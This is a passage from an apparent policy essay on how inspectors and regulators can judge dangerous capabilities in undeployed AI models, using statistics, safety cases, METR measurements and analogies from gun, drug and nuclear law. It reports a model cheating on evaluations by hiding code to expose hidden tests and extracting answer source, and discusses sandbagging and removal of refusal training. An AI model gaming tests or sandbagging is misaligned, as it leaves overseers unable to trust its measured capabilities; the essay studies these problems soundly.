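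METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, but most of those who saw the private data came to believe there was one. Their change of mind gives readers some evidence of what the missing pages contain, though the team didn't agree unanimously, and both its members and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the material. METR's independence adds some weight to its judgment. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and it depends on their goodwill to be invited back. It still published the finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

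### What each kind of access can establish

METR's investigation depended on internal records, but other inspectors may get access to a model without them. The table shows what an inspector can do with each kind of access.

| Access | What she can do | Claims she can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send the model tasks and read its answers | The model can do a task, if she sees it succeed | A failure may be due to refusals, sandbagging or too small a budget |
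| Fine-tuning | Train the model on her own examples, on the developer's computers | A thief or insider could reach a certain success rate after similar training | She may be teaching the skill, and she can't see inside the model |
| Weights | Examine activations, add noise and run any training she likes | The model probably has, or lacks, a hidden skill | The files may not be the ones staff use |
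| Internal records | Read logs, scores and incident reports, and interview staff | The developer's public statements match, or don't match, what it knows | The developer chooses and may edit the records |

An inspector can have the last of these without the others, as METR did. METR could establish that Anthropic had publicly understated its pace, but it could not confirm for itself that Model 4 can do any particular task. AISI was in the opposite position when it tested Mythos Preview. It watched the model take over a simulated network, which directly proves a skill, but the tests could not show whether Anthropic's engineers were getting even better results.

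Access to the logs and access to the model are most useful together. Suppose the logs show that a company's security engineers no longer check the model's work on web browsers. An inspector who reads this knows which skill to test, and if the model does badly, she has good reason to suspect sandbagging.

She can use the same combination to check that she has the right model. With queries alone, she would have to trust the developer about this. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. The inspector calculates the hash of the weights she is testing, then watches the developer calculate the hash of the weights on the servers its staff use. If the two hashes match, the files are identical.

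More access also increases the risk of theft, since every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. An inspector can avoid most of that risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, but then has to trust the developer's equipment. Inspectors also need to be there soon after a model is trained. Anthropic finished training both Model 3 and Model 4 during the roughly eleven weeks that METR spent at the company, so an inspector who came once a year would have missed at least one of them while it was new. Anthropic has since committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, an arrangement McCandlish describes as separate from METR's investigation.

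## Weighing mixed evidence and deciding who must prove what

A company may know that its undeployed model has a low prediction error, took part in a worrying incident, and failed every hacking test. Someone has to combine these facts to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the failures are the hardest to interpret. A model that writes one working attack on a web browser has shown that it can, even if all its later attempts fail, whereas a model that fails a hundred times may still be capable of it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Cases* that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability, by demonstrating it, but will find it harder to show that a model lacks one.

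Passing a test only proves that a model can do the task in that test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by the researcher Righetti that seems to contradict Clymer and colleagues. He holds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions, for example, may still be no help to a novice who wants to build a weapon. Righetti's view fits easy tests, where failing is good evidence that a model can't do something much harder, but passing proves little. Clymer and colleagues' view fits tests as hard as a real attack, where a pass proves a great deal and a failure much less.

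### What 100 failures can show

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the success rate at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 100 failures, *p* is about 3%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

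A 3% success rate may sound harmless, but an attacker can keep trying. His chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model succeeds on 3% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that the attacker's chance is no more than 5%, a tester would need to see about 5,800 attempts, all of them failures. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, that would cost about $58,000 for a single task.

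Most tests of difficult tasks are far smaller. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, but five failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%. Only two of the five attempts at each project used the finished model, and the rest used an earlier checkpoint. Two failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 78% for the finished model. METR sensibly treated these results as a small part of its evidence.

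### Failures with a common cause

The formula doesn't work if something makes many attempts fail together. A broken tool can ruin a whole batch, and a model that is sandbagging may fail a thousand times as easily as once. Repeating the same task can also add less evidence than it seems to. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten browser flaws, and the model either always or never exploits a given flaw. She has ten useful observations rather than 100, and the upper bound on the share of flaws the model can exploit is 26%.

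An attacker's attempts may not be independent. If a model can always break into 3% of hospitals and never into the others, an attacker who tries one hospital 100 times still has a 3% chance of getting in, but one who tries 100 different hospitals has a 95% chance of getting into at least one. Testers should therefore report whether they repeated one task or tried different ones.

### Forecasting rare successes

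Some prompts elicit a behaviour much more often than others, so a small test may miss the most effective ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how well those prompts would work. They first measure each tested prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. This can be above zero even if every answer so far has been a refusal. They then extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to a much larger set.

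The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern in how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the best 1% of prompts each work at least once in 10,000 tries, and the best 0.1% work at least once in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the logarithm is multiplied by 0.75 when the prompts are ten times as rare. If the pattern continues, the best prompt in 100,000 would work about 2% of the time, or 20 times as often as the best in 1,000.

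Jones and colleagues tested the method by asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for the best of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, their forecasts for the best prompt were too low 34% of the time. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence rather than of useful instructions in general.

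They also calculate the chance that at least one of *n* different prompts works:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one success can be high even if no single prompt works often. If 1,000 prompts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, trying each one once gives a 63% chance that at least one works.

The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. For an undeployed model, past staff requests may be a good guide to what staff will ask next month, but a poor guide to what a thief would try, especially since he can adapt to the model's answers. Measuring small probabilities also requires sampling many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering a model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with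 Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another estimator that could supply the probabilities for the forecasts, but neither method can predict a new kind of attack.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

An evaluator can combine test results with other evidence by using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the model has the skill, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model doesn't. Evidence with a ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the model has the skill, and evidence with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

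The evaluator starts with a probability that the model has the skill, based on what she already knew, such as how often similar models have had it. She converts this to odds by dividing it by the probability that the model lacks the skill, then multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. In this invented example, she starts at 20%, which is odds of 0.25.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the model has the skill | Chance of it if the model lacks the skill | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the skill afterwards |
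|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low prediction error | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| A hacking incident | 40% | 10% | 4 | 75% |
| A failed elicitation effort | 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 47% |

The final odds are 0.25 × 3 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.9, and 0.9 / 1.9 is about 47%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once she knows whether the model has the skill. The first two may share a cause. Training the model on far more code than usual would lower its prediction error on code, and might also lead staff to run more coding agents, giving the model more chances to cause an incident. Incidents would then be more common among models with low prediction error, even those that can't hack well. If 20% of low-error models without the skill have such an incident, instead of 10%, the second ratio falls from 4 to 2 and the final probability falls to 31%. If the incident adds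 nothing to what the prediction error already showed, the final probability is 18%, slightly below where she started.

The evaluator has to guess most of these numbers, so two careful people may disagree, but they can use the calculation to find where. One might think that a capable model would fail the elicitation effort 30% of the time, while the other thinks 60% because of sandbagging, which would make the second person's final probability 64%. They can then look for evidence about sandbagging.

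### How sure to be before acting

The probability at which a company should act depends on the cost of each mistake. A false alarm means taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. A missed danger means leaving out precautions that were needed. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed danger costs *M*, acting is better on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

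If a missed danger costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability is above 10%.

A 47% chance that the model has the skill easily justifies precautions, but it falls short of "more likely than not," which is roughly what a claimant has to prove in an ordinary civil lawsuit. A company can therefore be right to isolate its model even when the evidence is too weak for an outsider to announce that the model has crossed the threshold.

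The decision to isolate the model can also stay the same when the probability changes. With a starting estimate of 5% instead of 20%, the evidence in the table gives 16%, which is still above 10%. If the starting estimate stays at 20% but the incident is given no weight, the result is 18%. The probability falls below 10% only if both changes apply, which gives 4.5%. People who disagree about only the starting estimate or only the incident can therefore still agree to isolate the model.

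More drastic measures require a higher probability. If an indefinite halt to training would do as much harm as the danger it prevents, the company should require a probability of at least 50%. The company can also use the rule to work out how good a new test has to be to clear the model. Lowering the probability from 47% to below 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.12, so the model would have to fail a test that no more than 12% of capable models fail.

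### Inability cases

A company that wants to show its model is below a threshold can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). An inability case is the simplest kind for an AI model, because it claims that the model could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues compare this to arguing that a diamond is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant.

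A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, first lists the ways people or the model itself could cause the harm. The case then depends on five claims:

- The model would have to succeed at certain safe test tasks before it could carry out any of these plans.
- It fails those tasks even after fine-tuning.
- The fine-tuning would have brought out the skill if the model had it.
- The model will still be unable to do the tasks if it learns or if someone modifies it.
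- The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers would be.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to hacking. In one part of its example, the developer claims that its model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a security apprentice could. The developer tests this with tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. The evidence includes test scores, experiments showing how well people of each skill level do without the model, and outside reviews of the elicitation. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, testers might choose tasks they expect the model to fail, or a foreign government might have better fine-tuning data than the testers have.

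Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying them through the argument. If the five claims above are each 95% likely and independent, the chance that all are true is only 77%. If one is false, the model may still be safe, but the case no longer proves that it is.

Inability cases work best for weak models. An easy way to make one, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is to show that a new model does worse on general benchmarks than an older model already judged safe. A company can't do that with its strongest model yet. It can instead test whether the model overcomes a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, or simulate most of an attack from start to finish. Clymer and colleagues expect inability cases to stop working as models become more useful, because a model that could do half of all office work would probably have some of the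 dangerous skills too.

The Goemans template also has a weakness specific to undeployed models. Nobody can list every new kind of attack in advance, so the developer promises to monitor the model's use after release and take it offline if a danger appears. If nobody outside the company uses the model, there is little to monitor, and if a thief has copied the weights, the company can't take that copy offline.

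### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows an inability argument working fairly well. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. To cover models that OpenAI might build over the next six months, METR projected the trend forward and allowed for the possibility that equally capable models had been in internal use 60 days before the release. Its high-end projection was about 13 hours by April 2026. METR adopted a more cautious upper bound of 20 hours and judged that even this was too low for a model to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research or surviving on its own outside the company.

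The same method soon became much less precise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, and that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and found that the result depended mainly on how it scored cheating. In some tasks the model looked for a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. In one, it hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested using the same software.

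| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

If a company had set its danger level at 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether the best estimate was above or below it. A safety buffer with a trigger at 10 hours would make the decision less sensitive to the rule, since all three estimates are above 10 hours. Scoring mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose estimate rose only to 3 hours and 50 minutes if METR counted cheating as success. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so much because the suite has few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the most informative ones.

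How to score cheating should depend on the threshold. If the threshold concerns automated research, cheating should count as failure, because a company can't use an experiment whose result the model faked. If it concerns hacking, breaking into a test's hidden files is some evidence of the skill, although it doesn't show that the model could have done the original task. Ideally, testers should fix the flaw in the test and run the task again. They should at least choose the scoring rule before they see the scores, or a company could pick whichever rule keeps its model below the threshold.

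METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That is a reasonable judgement, but it depends on the developer's data and on the trend continuing. This kind of evidence would be least reliable for an undeployed model that broke sharply with the trend, which would also be the most important model to catch.

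*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is some evidence that those models couldn't yet replace researchers, and the case that a model can't automate research might now depend more on such tests of judgement than on programming tests. But people have to grade that work by hand, so testers will usually have fewer attempts to learn from.

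### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI took on that burden itself when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. A law could place the burden on every developer, or leave regulators to prove that a model is dangerous.

*Taking control* (2023) argues that developers should bear the burden of proof. Its proposal would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had shown that its practices kept risks acceptably low. The paper criticizes company policies based on tests for dangerous capabilities because such policies allow development to continue until someone finds a danger. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set the acceptable levels of risk. Developers would have to present evidence about the model itself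 and about their security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies.

This argument is especially persuasive for undeployed models, where the developer holds almost all the evidence. It also has precedents in food and drug regulation. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe. They object to AI companies both choosing their own thresholds and deciding whether a model has crossed them.

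Opponents can reply, as they can to the "cannot rule out" rule, that nobody can prove a negative. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes AISI as saying that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe, and even *Taking control* concedes that experts don't know how to show that one is. A strict burden of proof could then effectively ban every strong model, including harmless ones.

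The reply works against a demand for certainty, but regulators can ask for less. They could require a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that a team with a stated budget would succeed at a stated task less than 0.1% of the time. This is still a negative claim, but about 3,000 independent attempts that all failed would support it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should also state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that their testers are as skilled as likely attackers. A critic could then challenge a particular assumption without having to find the dangerous behaviour herself.

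Opponents are right that this won't help a developer whose model has the skill. That developer can't honestly make an inability case, so a rule that accepted nothing else would ban the model. Clymer and colleagues describe an alternative called a control case, in which the developer argues that restrictions around the model prevent it from causing a catastrophe. For an undeployed model, those could include isolation, monitoring and limits on which staff may use it. But a control case only works if the weights are secure, so the developer would have to prove that its security can stop the likely thieves.

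Clymer and colleagues also recommend that an independent team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, because whoever writes a safety case may leave out a threat and the reviewers may not notice. A similar concern arose in Britain after the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case. With an undeployed model, the independent team would need access to the model and the company's records.

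Regulators could also vary the burden of proof with the severity of the measure. They could require isolation and monitoring until the developer shows that these are unnecessary. A regulator that wants to make a company delete a model or permanently stop training should itself have to provide much stronger evidence of danger, as long as it has the power to inspect the model and obtain the company's records.

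## How other fields of law prove capability without use

Several fields of law attach consequences to what a thing could do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. American gun law covers some objects that can't yet fire. Judges sentence drug makers partly by what their laboratories could have produced, and nuclear inspectors estimate how quickly a country could obtain the material for a bomb. Researchers have compared AI with nuclear arms control, but the comparisons below with firearms, drug laboratories and the Iraqi weapons error are the author's own.

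### Rifles that could become machine guns

In the United States, the National Firearms Act requires owners to register machine guns, which fire more than one shot for each pull of the trigger. The Act covers any weapon that "can be readily restored" to fire that way. AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026) reports that a revised official definition that took effect in May 2026 kept the phrase.

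In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle*, Judge Moore (2006) explained for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, how to apply the legal definition of a machine gun. A company had built the rifle from cut-up pieces of an M-14, a military weapon capable of automatic fire, and had modified it to fire one shot at a time. Federal agents seized it because its owner had not registered it as a machine gun. The government didn't have to show that the rifle had ever fired automatically in its new form.

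An examiner from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) estimated the conversion would take about 45 minutes. Alverson's expert thought it would take four to six hours to the manufacturer's standard, or two to three hours with handmade parts that might malfunction. The judges used the longest estimate, six hours, because at that stage of the case they had to read disputed evidence in Alverson's favour. They still ruled, two to one, that the rifle was a machine gun.

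Moore listed eight factors that courts had considered in such cases. The last column of the table gives each factor's nearest equivalent for an AI model.

| Factor | Question about the weapon | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long would the work take? | Staff time and training time |
| Ease | How difficult is it? | How many methods fail before one works |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill does it require? | The skill of the likely attacker |
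| Equipment | What tools does it require? | Computing hardware |
| Availability | How easily can someone get any missing parts? | Access to training examples, tools and scaffolding |
| Expense | What would it cost? | The total cost in dollars |
| Scope | How much of the weapon has to change? | How far training has to alter the weights |
| Feasibility | Would the work damage the weapon? | Whether training damages the model's other skills |

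Most of these are parts of an elicitation budget, so "readily restored" is much like a capability defined at a given budget. The court also judged the effort relative to the object. In Moore's example, people would probably call a car readily restorable if it needed ten hours and $500 of work, but not a skateboard that needed the same.

Earlier cases show roughly where the limit lies. One court had counted a gun as a machine gun even though converting it took an eight-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop. Another had refused to count a museum's guns as machine guns, because restoring them would have taken an expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000 and parts that nobody could find in the country. The work could have taken more than 30 hours and left the guns dangerous to fire. Judge Griffin, who dissented in Alverson's case, thought even four to six hours of an expert's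 time was too much. He cited a record from Congress suggesting that the phrase covered only "a simple mechanical operation".

The rifle's manufacturer had assured Alverson in a letter that nobody could convert it without damaging it or making it useless. The majority gave the letter little weight compared with the estimate from Alverson's own expert. A developer's assurance that it has deleted a dangerous skill from a model deserves similar caution, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge that such training was supposed to remove. Moore also mentioned an unpublished decision in which a missing part was no defense, because the owner could have bought one on the open market. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't rely on a thief lacking training examples that he could buy.

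The analogy fails for estimating how much effort a conversion would take. Alverson's expert could estimate the hours in advance because gunsmiths can see which parts an M-14 is missing and predict what a new part will do. An engineer can't tell from a model's weights what it lacks for hacking. OpenAI's team had to fine-tune gpt-oss to learn that fine-tuning barely improved its hacking. An estimate of the effort needed to convert a model is therefore of little use until someone has tried.

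The harm also grows differently, because a criminal who wants 100 machine guns has to convert 100 rifles, while a thief who has converted one copy of a model can duplicate it at almost no cost. Six hours is about the longest a rifle conversion can take and still seem "ready", but a model may be a serious danger even if it takes six months to convert.

### Kits and starter guns

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers ordinary firearms and any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. Businesses that sell such weapons must have a licence, mark each weapon with a serial number and run background checks on buyers. In 2022 ATF issued a rule applying these duties to some kits of parts that people assemble into guns at home. Gun makers and hobbyists sued, arguing that the Act couldn't cover any kit, however easy it was to assemble.

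The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch's opinion focused on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit before made a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

The Court could compare the kit with starter guns, which the Act expressly covers, so it didn't have to decide how many minutes of work were too many. Starter guns normally fire blanks at sporting events, but a person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour. Finishing the kit took no more time, skill or equipment, so the kit qualified too.

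Regulators could compare AI models in the same way. OpenAI has designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking. If testers could get another company's undeployed model to produce equally serious attacks with no more effort, that model would belong in the same category. Nobody would first have to agree on an exact budget. The method depends on the first designation being right and on testers having access to both models.

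Another part of the Court's reasoning is harder to apply to AI. Before asking about conversion, the Court asked whether the object was a weapon at all, which depends on its intended function. An industrial tool that drives a bolt with an explosive charge is not a weapon. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended function, much like a metalworking lathe, which can make gun parts and thousands of harmless things. An AI law that copied only the conversion test could therefore cover almost every strong model, unless it also specified the danger and limited the budget.

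### When a list of factors is too vague

The Court left open how incomplete a kit must be before it no longer counts as a weapon. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it stops being a heap. Under ATF's rule, a raw casting or an unmachined block of metal doesn't count as a gun's frame until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

On 17 August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in Fort Worth, Texas, held that the rule was unconstitutional because it violated the right to bear arms and was too vague. The Supreme Court had not addressed either ground, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) explains that ATF weighed eight factors, essentially the same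 as Moore's, and could consider others. O'Connor objected that the rule never fixed the point at which a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm. He wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition", as quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

Clements (2026) notes in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions* that the government could appeal and that the rule still applied to everyone outside the case. Other courts have been more tolerant of the word "readily", which, as ATF pointed out when it issued the rule, had repeatedly survived vagueness challenges in machine-gun law. But Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, quotes the gun-rights lawyer Stephen Halbrook on a 1998 case in which the Sixth Circuit, which later decided Alverson's case, found "may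 be readily assembled" too vague in a city ordinance.

An AI law that listed factors without a limit would invite the same complaint. A company has to know whether a duty will apply before it trains a model, and it can't work that out from a list of eight factors. A fixed budget, such as two skilled engineers, a month and $50,000, gives much clearer notice. But a company could avoid the duty by arranging for conversion to cost $51,000. A regulator could reduce that problem by adding precautions gradually as the cost of conversion falls, so that a $1,000 difference never matters much.

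Halbrook also cites *Staples v. United States*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to prove that the owner knew about the features that brought his weapon under the law. This is fair to someone who unknowingly buys an altered rifle, but a similar rule for AI would reward developers for not testing their models. A law that punished only developers who knew what their models could do would therefore also have to require them to test for those capabilities.

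### What a drug laboratory could have made

Federal drug sentences depend heavily on quantity. If the police find a laboratory but little of the drug, the judge has to approximate the quantity. Under the official commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines, the judge may consider prices, financial records, similar deals and "the size or capability of any laboratory involved".

A chemist can use the ingredients, the equipment or both to estimate how much of a drug a laboratory could make. Suppose the police find 2,000 grams of the main ingredient, and each gram yields at most one gram of the drug, so the laboratory could make at most 2,000 grams. If people working in such conditions usually lose half, a realistic figure is 1,000 grams. The equipment may set a lower limit. If it can make only 100 grams at a time, and the evidence shows that the defendant planned six batches, the figure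 falls to 600 grams.

Appeals courts have accepted estimates of this kind even when a laboratory was incomplete. In *United States v. Havens* (1990), the Tenth Circuit upheld a sentence based on what a methamphetamine laboratory could have produced, although some necessary chemicals were missing. But in *United States v. Eschman* (2000), the Seventh Circuit rejected an estimate that assumed a perfect yield, with every gram of the ingredient becoming a gram of methamphetamine. The trial judge had no adequate evidence that Eschman could achieve this with his equipment and methods, so the appeals court ordered a new sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission later dealt with the uncertainty by basing its guideline penalties for that ingredient on an assumed yield of 50%.

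Inferring a model's ability from its training compute is similar. Compute corresponds to the ingredients, and the efficiency of the developer's training methods to the yield. *Eschman* is a reason not to assume that every developer gets as much from its compute as the best one does. A standard assumption like the 50% yield is easier to defend if everyone knows it is a convention and the developer can offer better evidence about its own model.

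The analogy has three serious weaknesses. A chemist knows the maximum yield because the atoms in 2,000 grams of an ingredient limit how much of the drug it can make. Nobody knows the maximum ability that a given amount of compute can produce, and Suleyman's claim that Microsoft matched an OpenAI base model with a quarter of the compute suggests that even the best current methods fall well short of it. A chemist can also tell from the ingredients which drug the laboratory was making, but nobody can tell from the amount of compute whether a model is better at hacking or poetry. Finally, a judge estimates how much of a drug someone could have made when sentencing a person already convicted of a drug offence, whereas the question for an undeployed model is usually whether it has the dangerous skill at all.

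Criminal sentencing and danger thresholds also differ in whose ability matters. A criminal sentence should reflect what the defendant could have done, so the Seventh Circuit was right to look for evidence about Eschman. A danger threshold has to cover anyone likely to get hold of the model, including people more skilled than its owner. A cautious estimate is low in a criminal case but high for a safety threshold.

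### How close a country is to a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and research into weapons. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Under this numerical "cannot rule out" rule, the IAEA can treat missing material as serious without showing that a country knows how to build a bomb.

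Breakout time is how long a country would need, after deciding to do so, to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed / enrichment work the country can do per month

Suppose a country needs 6,000 units of enrichment work to produce enough uranium for one bomb, and its centrifuges can do 1,000 a month. Its breakout time is six months. If it starts with partly enriched uranium and needs only 1,000 more units, the time falls to one month, although it has built no new centrifuges. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more, up from an American estimate of two to three months. Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to turn the material into a usable weapon, and it doesn't show whether a government intends to build one.

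An undeployed model also has something like a breakout time, which is how long someone with access would need to turn it into a working tool for a particular kind of harm. If an insider could remove a model's refusal training in an afternoon, its breakout time would be an afternoon for any skill that only refusals were holding back. The IAEA schedules its inspections according to how long it would take to turn nuclear material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of weapon-ready material within about a month, and the loss of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, within about a year. Inspections of an AI company couldn't be frequent enough to match a breakout time of an afternoon, so short breakout times call for continuous monitoring or stronger security.

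Baker made a more detailed comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), looking mainly at whether inspectors could verify rules on AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That is encouraging for limits on training but much less relevant to a finished model, because counting a company's chips doesn't show what the model can do.

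The greatest difference is that physicists know how a bomb works and can calculate how much uranium it needs, whereas a model's skills are unknown. Some think the IAEA's figures are too high for a skilled weapons designer, but physicists can settle much of that argument with calculations and old test data. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure. Pachocki's proposed limits on log-perplexity come closest, but he can't predict which abilities will appear at 0.68. Uranium is also easier to guard. A country needs large plants to enrich it, inspectors can weigh it, and a theft leaves less behind, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original files unchanged.

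### Evidence of hidden nuclear work

Inspectors also have to look for work that a country hasn't declared. They study purchases of specialized equipment, compare satellite images and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic uranium particles. Each kind of evidence may have an innocent explanation. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared any enrichment to that level. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported second-hand equipment. In 2005, after comparing the particles with samples from Pakistan, the IAEA reported that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of them. OpenAI had a similar doubt about GPT-6 Astra's results, so it retested the model on newer software flaws in case it had seen the answers to the older ones in training.

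The IAEA's final assessment of Iran's past weapons work, published in December 2015, is a good model for reporting mixed evidence because the agency reported separate findings instead of a single verdict. It assessed that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It also assessed that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

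The agency was just as careful not to treat concealment as proof of what had happened at a site. It had asked about a building at Parchin, a military site where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives. It found that satellite images and samples didn't support Iran's account of the building's purpose, but it concluded only that Iran's extensive alterations there had seriously undermined verification.

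A report on an undeployed model could separate its findings in the same way. It might state that the model reliably finds flaws in browsers, that it can probably turn some of them into working attacks, and that there is no credible evidence that it can take over a well-defended network. Readers could then reject one finding without rejecting the rest, and inspectors could revise each as evidence arrived. The IAEA had to revise its own findings on Iran. In 2015 it had no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with possible weapons work, but in May 2025, after further investigation, it concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme until the early 2000s.

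### The mistake about Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They had some grounds for suspicion. International inspectors had missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991. For years after the war, the Iraqi government obstructed and deceived inspectors. Iraq was also buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium, although specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets.

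Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the United Nations Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. Search teams found no stockpiles, and the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein had been deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq still had them, partly to deter Iran.

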